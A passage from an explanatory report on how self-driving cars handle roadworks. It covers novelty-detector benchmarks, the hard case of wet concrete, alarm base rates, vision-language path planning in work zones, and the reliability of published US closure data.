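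These methods use different networks and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of each formula, and PEBAL's low score is weak evidence against energy. Shoeb and colleagues compared simple measures on the same modern network. On Lost and Found, using each pixel's highest raw score gave a result of 60.2, against 36.9 for a measure based on probabilities. The highest raw score is closely related to energy. For the ordinary road pixel above, the highest raw score is 5 and the energy is −5.07.

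Training a network on examples of unfamiliar objects also helps. Engineers paste unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, into street scenes and train the network to treat them as unfamiliar. RbA scored 95.1 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles with this training and 87.9 without it. Shoeb and colleagues warn that a network may learn to recognise the pasted examples rather than unfamiliar objects in general. In their experiments, the training also made the networks about two points worse at labelling familiar things.

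### From Lost and Found to WayPOP

Researchers have tested novelty detectors mainly by adding odd objects to road scenes, or by searching for pictures that already contain them.

| Test | Year | Source of the unusual objects | Size of test set | Types of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | Placed on German streets | 1,203 images | 9 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 2019 | Pasted into street photographs | 1,000 images | 12 |
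| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 2021 | Found in photographs on the web | 100 images | 26 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 2021 | Placed on Swiss and German roads | 327 images | 31 |
| CODA | 2022 | Found in existing driving datasets | 1,500 images | Up to 32 per dataset |
| STU | 2025 | Mostly placed on quiet roads | 8,022 lidar scans | – |
| WayPOP | 2026 | 3D models added to Waymo recordings | 19,665 images | About 670 |

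Most of the image tests are designed for networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with 19 scored categories. Lost and Found originally counted children and bicycles as unusual, although Cityscapes contains both. Chan and colleagues removed those images and others with faulty labels, which left 1,043. Fishyscapes avoided staging scenes by pasting objects into photographs, but a detector may succeed on it by spotting the pasting. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs and keeps its test labels private so that nobody can tune a detector to them. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly test focuses on things like animals and odd vehicles, and its obstacle test on boxes and debris.

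CODA is the most relevant of the older tests to roadworks, because its unusual objects include traffic cones and barriers. Nekrasov and colleagues object that these may also appear in the training data, which would make them rare but not new. *OoDIS* (2024) cites an estimate that about 90% of CODA's labelled objects are truly anomalous. Whether an object is new depends on the training set. For example, a cone is an anomaly to a network trained on Cityscapes but an ordinary object to one trained on ROADWork. Robotaxi companies have larger datasets, so fewer objects should be new to their cars.

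### High scores on old tests, low scores on new ones

The best results on SegmentMeIfYouCan are now close to the maximum. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each patch's features are under every known category, using two networks pretrained with a method called DINOv3. It scored 95.5 on obstacles and 95.9 on anomalies. With one type of network, switching from conventional training to DINOv3 raised the average score on the paper's development tests from 51.9 to 68.7.

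When SAFe catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, it wrongly flags 0.04% of the ordinary road pixels. In a picture of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels that is 39% road, that is about 330 pixels on average, the area of an 18-by-18 square. The number of false alarms on a drive depends on whether these errors appear as a small square in every picture or a large patch in a few.

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports scores of 96.6 on anomalies and 90.6 on obstacles. Mu, Chen and Xu argue that most detectors look for strange textures and therefore miss familiar things in the wrong place, such as a cone or a rubbish bin standing in a lane. To correct this, they made over 6,000 training pictures by moving background objects from street scenes onto the road, but this lowered their score on small, isolated obstacles. On anomalies, they beat the next method by only 0.3 points in a test of 100 pictures. The two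 papers' scores for RbA on the same tests also differ by more than three points, so small differences in rank mean little.

Newer tests are much harder. On the road-anomaly part of ISSU, a larger benchmark from 2025, the Cityscapes version of SAFe scored only 28.7 on one set of images and 32.1 on another, but it scored 85.8 and 93.8 on ISSU's obstacles. Detectors seem to have become good at finding objects on a road surface, but not at finding unusual things wherever they appear in a scene.

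de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, found a similar contrast within one set of pictures. Lost and Found normally counts only pixels in the road area, and their version of PixOOD scored 87.5 under that rule. When they scored the whole picture, the result fell to 0.2 because of false alarms away from the road. Some of those alarms may have been for truly unfamiliar things, since Chan and colleagues report that the dataset labels only the road surface and the obstacles. A car could ignore alarms away from the road, but it would then depend on another network to decide where the road is.

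Speed is another problem. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process a picture on a powerful graphics processor, and a car at 40 mph travels 138 metres in that time. PixOOD now runs at 75 pictures a second on a small computer suited to vehicles, but only on pictures shrunk to 640 pixels wide. The score of 87.5 came from pictures 2,048 pixels wide, in which a distant obstacle covers about ten times as many pixels.

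For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues drove a car with eight cameras and a high-resolution lidar past objects they had placed on the road, such as a computer monitor and a surfboard. They adapted five novelty methods to lidar. The best was disagreement between networks, which scored an AP of 5.2 but does badly on camera images. Only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan belong to an unusual object, so this score is far better than chance. But the method outlined only 17% of the objects well enough to count, even though the test left out objects more than 50 metres away or with fewer than five lidar points.

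In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) inserted computer-generated objects into real Waymo recordings from five cameras. They scored detectors by panoptic quality, which multiplies the average overlap between predicted and true outlines of correctly found objects by a detection score that penalises misses and false alarms. The best method reached 34.6 out of 100 on unknown objects. Its average overlap was good, at 80%, but its detection score was only 43%. If misses and false alarms were equally common, it found 43% of the unknown objects, and 43% of its detections were correct.

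Mohan and colleagues also gave five open-vocabulary models general prompts such as "debris" and "road hazard". Four of them scored about 1 or less on the unknown objects. General prompts are evidently not enough for these detectors, though larger vision-language models may well do better.

### Why wet concrete is a hard case

Nearly all of these tests place something unusual on ordinary ground, whereas fresh concrete looks like ordinary ground but cannot support a car. It fits the observation in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) that rare failures often come from an unusual variation in an otherwise typical scene.

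A novelty detector measures how different something looks from the training data, not how dangerous it is. It can flag a mural painted on the road that is safe to drive over, and miss a freshly poured concrete slab that resembles hundreds of wet roads in the training data. If the slab's features fall among those of the wet roads, a better formula or a lower threshold will not separate them.

Some tests and detectors make the problem worse. In the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle test, Chan and colleagues label all drivable ground as "not obstacle", even where it looks different from the rest of the road. This is sensible for a repaired patch or a puddle, but it penalises detectors that flag unusual ground. Wet concrete would arguably count as an obstacle under their rules, since a car cannot drive on it, but the obstacles in the pictures are things like stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

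SAFe goes further and deliberately suppresses alarms on the ground. A separate model finds everything that looks like road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky, and the software resets those areas to the lowest novelty score in the image. In one example, this removes a false alarm over a drawing on the road. It would also remove a correct alarm over wet concrete if the model classified the concrete as road.

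*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) describes an off-road vehicle that relies on the same assumption. Once its software has recognised ground as trail, it never treats that ground as unknown. Most of the substantial damage during the project came from hitting ditches too fast. This rule may not have been the cause, but it would give no warning of a ditch in ground that looked like trail.

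Adding depth is unlikely to solve the problem either. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) reports strong results for obstacles on the road with a method that uses estimated depth, but a slab level with the road has almost no height to measure.

None of these tests seems to cover wet concrete or other ground that looks sound but cannot support a car. Even WayPOP, with its 670 objects, only places them on top of flat, visible ground that its software has found. Researchers who study dangerous ground usually train a network to recognise it. Karnekar and colleagues did this for mud and ponding concrete, and Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier classifier for eight kinds of road event, including flooding, landslides and road collapse. These networks can recognise a hazard that someone has labelled, but they cannot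 show whether a car would notice one that nobody anticipated.

A novelty detector might still help indirectly. Wooden forms, trowels and a half-finished kerb may look unfamiliar even if the wet concrete does not. Detecting them could prompt the car to slow down before it reached the concrete.

### About one real alarm in a hundred

Suppose a car meets a truly novel hazard once in 10,000 km. Its detector catches 95% of such hazards and raises one false alarm every 100 km. Over 10,000 km, it produces on average 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

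0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.94%, or about one in 106.

A detector that caught every hazard would raise this only to one in 101. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect.

| One false alarm every | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.9% |
| 1,000 km | 9% |
| 10,000 km | 49% |
| 100,000 km | 90% |

These rates are assumptions, and no robotaxi company seems to have published its own. But even one false alarm per 100 km is a demanding target. At an average of 50 km/h, 100 km takes two hours, and a detector that checks 25 pictures a second would check 180,000 in that time. If it were wrong about one picture in 1,000, it would flag 180 ordinary pictures.

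In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, a detector with the assumed rates would raise about 64,000 false alarms and 610 real ones each week. It would also miss about 32 hazards.

Software can discard alarms that last for only one picture, but a shadow or an odd manhole cover may look strange from every angle and so keep setting off the alarm. The software must also follow the same object from picture to picture. In the WayPOP test across all five cameras, a tracker given perfect outlines scored only 62 out of 100 for keeping each unknown object's identity consistent.

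Taking the car's surroundings into account can help more. If novel hazards were a hundred times as common near roadworks, at one per 100 km, about 49% of the same detector's alarms there would be real. That figure is probably too high, because roadworks also contain many harmless things that look strange. Even so, there is good reason to treat an alarm behind a row of cones more seriously than one on an empty street.

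Engineers cannot work out from the published scores where to set the alarm threshold. AP averages over all thresholds, and Shoeb and colleagues point out that some object-level scores use a threshold chosen with the help of the test's own labels. A company has few labelled examples of real surprises to help it choose a threshold, and for some detectors a small change in threshold makes a large difference.

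### What the car should do about an alarm

If only one alarm in 106 is real, responding is worthwhile on average only if the harm prevented in the real case is more than 105 times the harm a needless response causes. Slowing down gently can meet this condition. A car that drops from 40 to 25 mph for 100 metres loses a little over three seconds, not counting the time spent changing speed. At that rate, a hundred false alarms in 10,000 km would add less than six minutes. The lower speed also more than halves the car's stopping distance on a wet road and gives its sensors more time to examine the patch.

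Hard braking is much less likely to be acceptable, because it can cause a crash. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of people who use driver-assistance systems, one driver describes a car suddenly braking at 75 on a freeway. Another warns that such a car might brake harder than a person would on a slick road and lose its grip. These are drivers' impressions and do not show how often this happens or whether a novelty detector was involved. But they illustrate the risk that Xiaomi limited by not letting its emergency braking react to cones and barriers.

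Even at low speed, a car that stops altogether can block a street, as happened in the San Francisco flood, or prompt drivers behind to swerve into the next lane. If robotaxis stopped at every false alarm in the fleet example, they would block traffic about 9,000 times a day.

A more workable design would slow the car at the first alarm, then use closer views, the cones nearby and the tracks of other vehicles to decide whether to continue. If doubt remained, the car would stop before the patch, preferably out of the traffic lane, and ask remote staff for help. Shoeb and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on how novelty alarms should affect planning, and that an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo.

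Slowing down for wet concrete helps only if the car then stops or goes round it. Driving slowly over an unknown object may limit the damage, but a car that enters a fresh slab at walking pace will still sink.

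## Experiments on choosing a path through a work zone

To get around wet concrete, a car needs a path that stays on firm ground and on the open side of the cones. Most path planners are trained on ordinary traffic, where a good path usually follows the painted lane. Some engineers hope that vision-language models will handle roadworks better. These models are trained on huge collections of images and text, so they may be able to interpret an arrow board and a slanting row of cones together, even in an arrangement that was not in their training data.

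### How a vision-language model outputs a path

*ColaVLA* (2025) describes two designs. In one, the model outputs the path as text, often after a written explanation. In the other, it produces a manoeuvre or a rough path, which a separate planner turns into precise motion.

ROADWork, the collection of US work-zone images, also includes paths that human drivers took. Each path is a series of points on a photograph 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. A model takes the photograph and outputs its own points, such as (960, 900) and (935, 840), and researchers measure how far these lie from the driver's. The points carry no times, so tests on ROADWork cover where a car would go, but not how fast it would travel or whether it would stop for a worker with a paddle.

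### Six models and eight failure patterns

In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six models on ROADWork. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are general models, while DriveLM, SimLingo and RoboTron-Drive were built for driving. The abstract gives a failure rate of 68.0%, but the results table lists failures in 70% to 82% of scenarios, depending on the model.

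One figure is the failure rate for cases and the other is the rate for scenarios. A case fails if its average displacement error (ADE) exceeds 50 pixels and its final displacement error (FDE) exceeds 100 pixels. A scenario groups several cases and fails if more than half of them fail. This majority rule can make the scenario failure rate higher than the case failure rate. If every scenario had five cases and each case failed independently 68% of the time, 81% of scenarios would fail.

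To find out what went wrong, Liao and colleagues recorded the objects around the car, and their positions, in the scenes where every model failed. Software sorted these scenes into ten groups, which people merged into eight patterns. The table gives the average FDE in pixels for the six models and for a remedy called REACT-Drive.

| Failure pattern | Six models | REACT-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Dense cones or drums on the pavement | 318 | 122 |
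| Dead-end road | 550 | 110 |
| Large work vehicles in the way | 238 | 118 |
| Borrowing another lane to pass the work | 326 | 38 |
| Lane shift across the work zone | 392 | 146 |
| Overreaction to signs | 308 | 83 |
| Accelerating out of the work zone | 329 | 69 |
| Turning through the work zone | 514 | 127 |

Dead ends and turns caused the largest errors, which makes sense because they require the biggest change of direction.

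Liao and colleagues also compare Qwen2.5-VL's FDE of 285.9 pixels on ROADWork with its 106.4 pixels on ordinary roads. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of roadworks, because 285.9 is the model's average over the eight patterns, which came from scenes where every model had failed. Even on ordinary roads, the model's average was above the 100-pixel limit.

### Reusing corrections from earlier failures

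REACT-Drive builds a library of corrections before the car sets out. A vision-language model receives an image of a failed path, along with the path the human driver took. It fills in a form with rules, such as which side to pass on and whether to return to the original lane afterwards. It then writes a short program that marks part of the road as closed and picks a destination. The model tries again until the destination is close enough to the driver's, and the program then goes into the library.

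On the road, the system searches the library for a failure that resembles the scene ahead and runs the stored program. If nothing is similar enough, the vision-language model plans the path itself.

Averaged over the eight patterns, REACT-Drive had an average displacement error (ADE) of 54.7 pixels and a final displacement error (FDE) of 101.6, compared with 145.8 and 285.9 for Qwen2.5-VL alone. Both of its averages are still just above the limits that define a failure. REACT-Drive took 0.58 seconds per scene. It is unclear which model wrote the corrections, because the 54.7 and 101.6 figures are listed under Qwen2.5-VL in one table and under GPT-4o in another, where Qwen2.5-VL has 86.5 and 124.7.

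The comparison with ordinary training is weak too. Liao and colleagues report an ADE of 208 pixels for a version of Qwen2.5-VL that they trained on ROADWork, which is worse than the same model without that training. Other researchers have improved similar models with the same data, so this training probably went wrong.

REACT-Drive depends heavily on having a similar failure in its library. For turns through a work zone, its FDE was 275 pixels when the library covered only the other seven patterns, compared with 127 when it covered all eight. Liao and colleagues do not explain how they kept test scenes separate from stored ones. If the two overlapped, the reported errors would be too low, because each stored program has already passed a check against the driver's real destination.

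For a trial outside ROADWork, Liao and colleagues collected 100 images from 15 real work zones, and two of the researchers drew the reference paths by hand. REACT-Drive had an ADE of 64 pixels, against 128 for GPT-4o, the best of the four other models in the trial. None of REACT-Drive's paths hit an object, while GPT-4o's did in 3% of images, but with only 100 images that difference could easily be chance. No car drove any of these paths, because the researchers considered a live test in a work zone too dangerous.

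### Training a model to explain its path

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, tried to improve the model's own reasoning, which REACT-Drive leaves unchanged. They argue that vision-language models can detect cones but tend to explain a scene through more familiar objects, such as traffic lights and pedestrians.

Their software first listed the objects in each ROADWork scene, with their rough positions and distances, and marked those along the driver's path. A large language model used this list to explain the driver's decision in the form "decision because key factors". It chose the factors without seeing later frames, so that it could not work backwards from the outcome. For the results below, GPT-5.2 both wrote and graded the explanations, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10.

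Researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, to produce an explanation, a manoeuvre and a path of 15 points. The five possible manoeuvres were going straight, steering left or right, and steering sharply left or right. In a final round of training, the model earned a full reward when its path curved the way its stated manoeuvre implied, and half the reward if only the direction matched. It earned no extra reward for staying close to the driver's path.

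| Model | ADE (pixels) | FDE (pixels) | Paths that hit an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, untrained on ROADWork | 19.4 | 58.7 | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained on ROADWork | 18.1 | 49.8 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.2, untrained on ROADWork | 16.1 | 47.2 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on paths only | 12.1 | 42.3 | 14.7% |
| With explanations | 11.9 | 41.5 | 12.3% |
| With explanations and manoeuvres | 11.0 | 38.4 | 11.5% |
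| With the agreement reward as well | 10.7 | 35.9 | 7.0% |

Ordinary training on human paths accounts for about four-fifths of the total fall in ADE. Explanations alone reduced ADE by only 0.2 pixels. The later stages had more effect on collisions, and the full method had half the collision rate of the version trained only on paths.

After the final round of training, the model's stated manoeuvre matched its path 100% of the time, up from 80%. A model could also achieve perfect agreement by stating "go straight" and drawing a straight line into the cones, but the lower path error suggests that this model did not. None of the five manoeuvres is "stop", so the model cannot learn from this reward to wait at a closure.

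Jiang and colleagues could not compare their method directly with REACT-Drive, whose code and model are not public. In *WorkDrive*, even the models without work-zone training had average errors of only 16 to 19 pixels, while the six models that Liao and colleagues tested on their failure patterns averaged about 190 pixels. One reason for the gap is that those patterns came from especially hard scenes. Another may be that Jiang and colleagues gave each model five points of the driver's path and asked it to predict the next 15, which makes the task easier.

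### Language as advice to a planner

A vision-language model can also help choose between paths that other software has drawn. Liu and colleagues used a geometric program to generate 120 possible paths for each ROADWork scene. In 87% of scenes, at least one was within 10 pixels of the human path, but the program often chose a worse one. The path it picked had about twice the error of the best one.

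The researchers then had a vision-language model draw a rough path, and gave more weight to candidates that resembled it. Finally, they searched for a nearby alternative if the chosen path entered the work area, crossed the cones or ended on the side the model had identified as closed. Together these steps cut the ADE from 12.9 to 11.8 pixels. The share of paths with a serious violation, such as hitting an object or crossing the cones, fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

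The combined system's advantage was greatest in the 137 scenes where the car had to change course to avoid a violation. It failed in 24% of them, compared with 34% for the geometric program alone.

The same experiment included two models that received a human's written description of the scene. About 5% of their paths still had a serious violation, three times the combined system's rate, because the models could not turn the description into a precise enough path.

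Adding language features less directly can make a planner worse. In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) added features from two general image models, DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. They tested the planner on WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of difficult scenes. The features summarise a whole picture.

| Measure | Original planner | With added features |
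|---|---|---|
| Rating, construction scenes | 7.71 | 6.99 |
| Rating, all scenes | 7.34 | 6.79 |
| ADE over five seconds | 3.35 m | 4.34 m |

Ratings fell in all nine types of scene the paper lists. Greer and colleagues suggest that a summary of the whole picture loses the positions of objects. A feature that amounts to "roadworks ahead" does not show the planner which side of the cones is open. Greer and colleagues tried only one way of adding the features, so their result does not rule out better methods.

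Models that write out their reasoning have since reached the top of Waymo's ranking. *DriveMA* (2026) reports a score of 8.079 for a model trained to name a manoeuvre that software can check against its path, an idea similar to WorkDrive's. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, reached 8.135 with Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo writes an explanation, and a separate part of the network uses both the scene and the explanation to produce the path.

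Seo and Joa trained a small controller to decide how strongly each explanation should influence the path, rather than trying to correct the explanations. A wrong explanation can misdirect the car, and even a correct one can change its path too much. They cite a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's explanations matched the scene. The best model in Waymo's 2025 challenge scored 7.986, so the improvement since then is small. The overall score averages eleven types of scene, so it does not show how well these models handle roadworks.

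### Pixels, metres and safe alternatives

A pixel covers more of the road at greater distances from the camera. The sideways distances below use Liu and colleagues' figure of about 2,060 pixels for the focal length of ROADWork's cameras.

| Distance ahead | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.24 m | 0.49 m |
| 30 m | 0.73 m | 1.5 m |
| 50 m | 1.2 m | 2.4 m |

An error of 50 pixels may be harmless near the car, but farther ahead it may put the car well into a closed lane. Errors in distance along the road look even smaller in the image. With the camera 1.5 metres above the ground, confusing a point 40 metres ahead with one 50 metres ahead produces an error of only about 15 pixels.

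A program can also achieve a low pixel error without using the picture. Liu and colleagues tested one that only extends the car's recent motion. Its ADE was 21.5 pixels, better than the 25.8 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without work-zone training. On average it would also pass both limits that Liao and colleagues used. The driver turned clearly away from the earlier direction in only about a quarter of the scenes, and nine in ten of these turns came in the last third of the path. Most points on the paths therefore test very little understanding of the roadworks.

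A path with a small error can still be unsafe. When the car had to borrow another lane, REACT-Drive had its smallest average displacement error (ADE), 22 pixels, but also its highest collision rate, 17%. Liao and colleagues explain that the correct path in these scenes sometimes runs close to the cones. Collision counts in images are also imperfect. Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of the human paths in their test failed at least one safety check, and they left those scenes out of their safety scores.

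Waymo's rating avoids some of these faults because experts grade several paths per scene, so a safe alternative to the human driver's path can earn a high score. Across 19 entries, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between this rating and path error. One entry had one of the lowest path errors but a much lower rating than most others.

A model earns a rated path's full score if its own path stays close enough to it. At about 25 mph or more, the limit is 1 metre sideways after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. Half a US lane is also about 1.8 metres wide, so a path could earn full marks with a wheel among the cones. Beyond these limits the score falls steeply, but never below 4. A path that heads towards road workers can therefore score 4, the same as a safe path that no rater considered.

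### When the scene does not react

All the ROADWork tests above are open-loop, meaning that the software plans a path on a recording but no car follows it. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the path, and the software must continue from wherever the car ends up. Small errors can then build up until the car faces a view that the software's training never covered. Xie and colleagues point out that open-loop tests also hide the trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car travels.

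Seo and Joa tested Alpamayo 1.5 with and without its explanations, both on recordings and in a simulator built from real drives. Removing the explanations lowered the path error by 3.3% on the recordings but led to more collisions in the simulator.

| Influence of the explanation | Simulated drives passed, out of 300 | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 243 | 21 |
| Unchanged | 252 | 13 |
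| Adjusted by the controller | 262 | 7 |

The gap of nine drives between the first two rows could be due to chance, but other researchers have found similar contradictions. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that plans lay closer to the human path in simulated drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in completed drives (2.0 metres).

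Such errors matter if a company uses path error to approve new software. *ContinualDrive* (2026) describes 12 attempts to update one planner. Two checks that used path error each approved six of the updates, and every approved version scored lower than the original in closed-loop driving, though the drop was clear for only three. Better open-loop measures exist. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between closed-loop results and a score that combines safety, progress and comfort, but the study covered only eight methods, and the score still ranked some of them in the wrong order.

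### Planners that know where every cone is

Most of these experiments leave it unclear whether a model chose a bad path because it had failed to detect something. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty in *Dash2Sim* by giving each planner the exact position of every vehicle and cone, plus a map of the permanent lanes. They tested the planners in 2,201 simulated scenes made from ROADWork's dashcam videos. Scores run from 0 to 100. For the main score, the car may use only the lanes along the human driver's route, while for the score in the last column it may use any lane on the map.

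| Planner | Type | Main score | Any lane allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 30.9 |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 43.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Fixed rules | 53.0 | 57.4 |
| Pluto with a rule-based safety check | Both | 57.5 | 68.8 |

The researchers kept only scenes in which replaying the human driver's path scored above 90. The planners often failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. The simulator supplied every cone, so these were not detection failures. Like Waymo's cars in the Bay Area, the planners may not have treated the row of cones as a boundary, or they may have favoured the lane on the map.

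The learned planners had trained on ordinary driving, so learning may still work in work zones despite their low scores. Rules also have an advantage in other rare situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop test on 28 kinds of difficult event, in which a rule-based planner succeeded 81% of the time and the best of 20 learned systems 62%.

### What this means for cars on the road

The 68% failure rate is a poor guide to how often a robotaxi would choose a bad path. The models in that test had to judge distance from camera images, while a robotaxi measures it with lidar and sees in every direction. Waymo also does not rely on its vision-language model alone to control the car. The results may matter more for cars that rely heavily on such models. According to Liao and colleagues, the Chinese carmakers Li Auto and Geely have begun to build them into their driving systems.

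Response time is a practical limit for all of them. The model that Liu and colleagues trained needed 0.7 seconds to identify the closed side and choose a manoeuvre, and 3.1 seconds to finish planning its path. At 40 mph, a car travels 55 metres in 3.1 seconds. Their system therefore always keeps a geometric path ready and uses the model's output when it arrives.

More sensors would correct many distance errors, but not the failures in the simulated scenes, where the planners already had the position of every object. Waymo's cars carry lidar and still drove between cones into closed lanes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that engineers should judge a reasoning model by whether it leads to safer paths rather than by how convincing its explanations are. The explanations could still help investigators. For every frame, the system built by Liu and colleagues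 records which side the model classified as closed, which checks the path passed and which part of the software chose it.

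## Warning the car in advance: closure data, maps and remote assistance

A car that learns about a closure early enough can take another route and never has to interpret the cones. The warning can come from a road agency's published data, from the company's own map, or from an official who orders cars out of an area. If a car reaches the roadworks anyway, remote staff can advise it.

### How agencies publish closures

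Most US road agencies announce roadworks on public travel websites, which rely on staff entering the data by hand. *Guidance for Incorporating Work Zone Data within Traffic Management Operations* (Knickerbocker, Ravichandra-Mouli and Bogati, 2024) says that these sites commonly show active work where there is none.

The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common format that lets software read closures from any agency that uses it. An entry gives the road, direction, start and end points, and times. It marks these details as "estimated" if a person entered them and "verified" if they came from a device with GPS. In 2021, the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) awarded about $2.4 million to 13 projects in 13 states to produce WZDx feeds. An industry group has since turned the format into a formal standard called Connected Work Zones.

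Verified entries depend on connected equipment. A connected arrow board reports its position and the pattern it is displaying, so it can show when a crew actually closes a lane. But it marks only the start of the closure, so software must still get the end point and expected duration from the agency's plan. Manufacturers also make connected cones and GPS beacons.

### One ramp closure, from schedule to route

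Suppose a contractor in California plans to close a freeway exit ramp from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025) describes how the state handles such plans. The contractor enters the location, lanes and times in a database run by Caltrans, the state's transport department. The database receives about 50,000 closure requests a month. Once Caltrans approves the closure, software converts it into an entry in the state's WZDx feed, which is still at the pilot stage. A robotaxi company could then download the entry, match it to its own map and remove the ramp from its cars' routes.

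| Step | Where delay or error can enter |
|---|---|
| Contractor enters the closure | Wrong ramp, direction or time |
| Caltrans approves and publishes it | The feed changes one to two minutes after the database does, but only if someone has updated the database |
| Crew closes the ramp | The crew starts early, starts late or cancels |
| Company downloads the feed | A change goes unnoticed until the next download |
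| Company matches the entry to its map | The entry lands on the freeway instead of the ramp beside it |
| Car receives a new route | The car has lost its connection or is already on the ramp |

If the crew closes the ramp at 9:40 and someone updates the database at 9:50, the feed changes by 9:52. A company that downloads the feed every five minutes may not have the change until 9:57. Its cars would then treat the ramp as open for 17 minutes after it closed, ten of which passed before anyone updated the database.

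States handle this human delay differently. Florida's contractors activate a closure in the state's system when they start it in the field and remove it when they finish. In Colorado, staff at a traffic management centre enter planned events, and software uses place and time to infer which arrow boards belong to which event. Colorado told ITE that this inference adds a lot of complexity and uncertainty.

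Published closure dates can differ widely from when the work takes place. One ramp closure in Colorado was listed as running from 1 December 2023 to 7 March, but Knickerbocker and colleagues found that the arrow boards in front of the ramp were on from 12:35 to 3:11 p.m. on 8 December. A car that relied on the listing could have avoided the ramp for three months, although crews may also have closed it at other times without a connected board.

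### How well the data match the road

Knickerbocker and colleagues compared published closures with actual roadworks. They collected 498,358 arrow-board activations in 18 states between January 2023 and August 2024, then checked three states' boards against the work zones published in those states' data feeds.

| State | Share of arrow-board time near a published work zone |
|---|---|
| Iowa, state roads only | 60.1% |
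| Iowa, all roads | 31.1% |
| Wisconsin | 11.3% |
| Colorado | 1.2% |

These shares understate how many real closures the feeds contained. A board left on in a storage yard counts as active, and in Wisconsin and Colorado the boards came from a single manufacturer. Iowa's figures are the most reliable, because the state has required contractors to use connected boards since 2021 and the researchers had data from all the major manufacturers. Even in Iowa, boards on state roads spent about 40% of their active time away from any published work zone.

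The published times and locations were also inaccurate. In Iowa, boards linked to estimated entries came on an average of 139 minutes after the listed start and stood an average of 0.51 miles beyond the listed starting point. For verified entries, the averages were 290 minutes and 0.99 miles. The report's abstract gives both differences in the opposite direction, but its analysis and charts show that the boards came on later and farther along. Verified entries probably did worse because operators preferred to link boards to long jobs, where work can begin well after the official start. The comparison covers only the 12% of pairs in which the board came on within a day of the listed start.

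A closure that starts later than listed is safer for a robotaxi than one that starts early. The car loses some time if it avoids an open ramp for two hours, but it gets no warning if it reaches a closure before the feed shows it. Some boards did come on before the listed start, which an average does not show.

Equipment confirmed few of the entries. In Iowa the share of confirmed entries peaked at 1.7% in May 2024, and the Wisconsin and Colorado feeds had none during the study. Iowa's staff had to link each board to a work zone by hand. They linked more after the state introduced automatic alerts, but often skipped short jobs because linking and unlinking took too long.

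Linking a board to a road automatically is difficult because the board's GPS position can match several roads or none. When Knickerbocker and colleagues searched within 25 feet of each board, 59% of activations had no road in range. When they searched within 150 feet, 58% had more than one. Such confusion is likely near exit ramps, which run close beside the freeway.

Official tests of the new standard check whether the data has the right structure, so a feed full of closures that ended last month could pass. *Connected Work Zone Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00 Validation Report* (Insignares and Gonzales, 2026) describes tests of two feeds, one from Colorado and one from the equipment maker Ver-Mac. Each test took seven minutes, and both feeds met all the mandatory requirements.

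### A trial with automated cars

USDOT has also given Pennsylvania's transport department (PennDOT) $8.4 million to test whether better information helps an automated car. PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project* covers 17 common work-zone layouts. The team planned to test all of them in simulation and on a closed track, and at least three on live roads. It also planned to fit transmitters to traffic control devices, workers and vehicles, coat markings and equipment to make them easier for sensors to detect, and give the car a detailed map of each layout.

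By July 2024 the project team was presenting lessons from the trial at a conference (Rhone, 2024, *ADS Demonstration*). The final evaluation, which PennDOT must submit to USDOT, does not seem to be public yet. It will be most useful if it includes runs in which the team removed one aid at a time. If the car had transmitters, coatings and an up-to-date map in every run, a good result would not show which of them helped. It would also be a poor guide to how the car handles ordinary roadworks, which have none of them.

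### Map updates and areas closed to the fleet

A company can also collect closure data through its own cars, which update the shared map when they detect roadworks. If one of these cars passes a newly closed ramp every five minutes, and an update takes 20 minutes to reach the fleet, about four more cars will arrive without a warning. If the first car fails to recognise the closure, it sends no update, and the next car may miss the closure too because it probably runs the same software.

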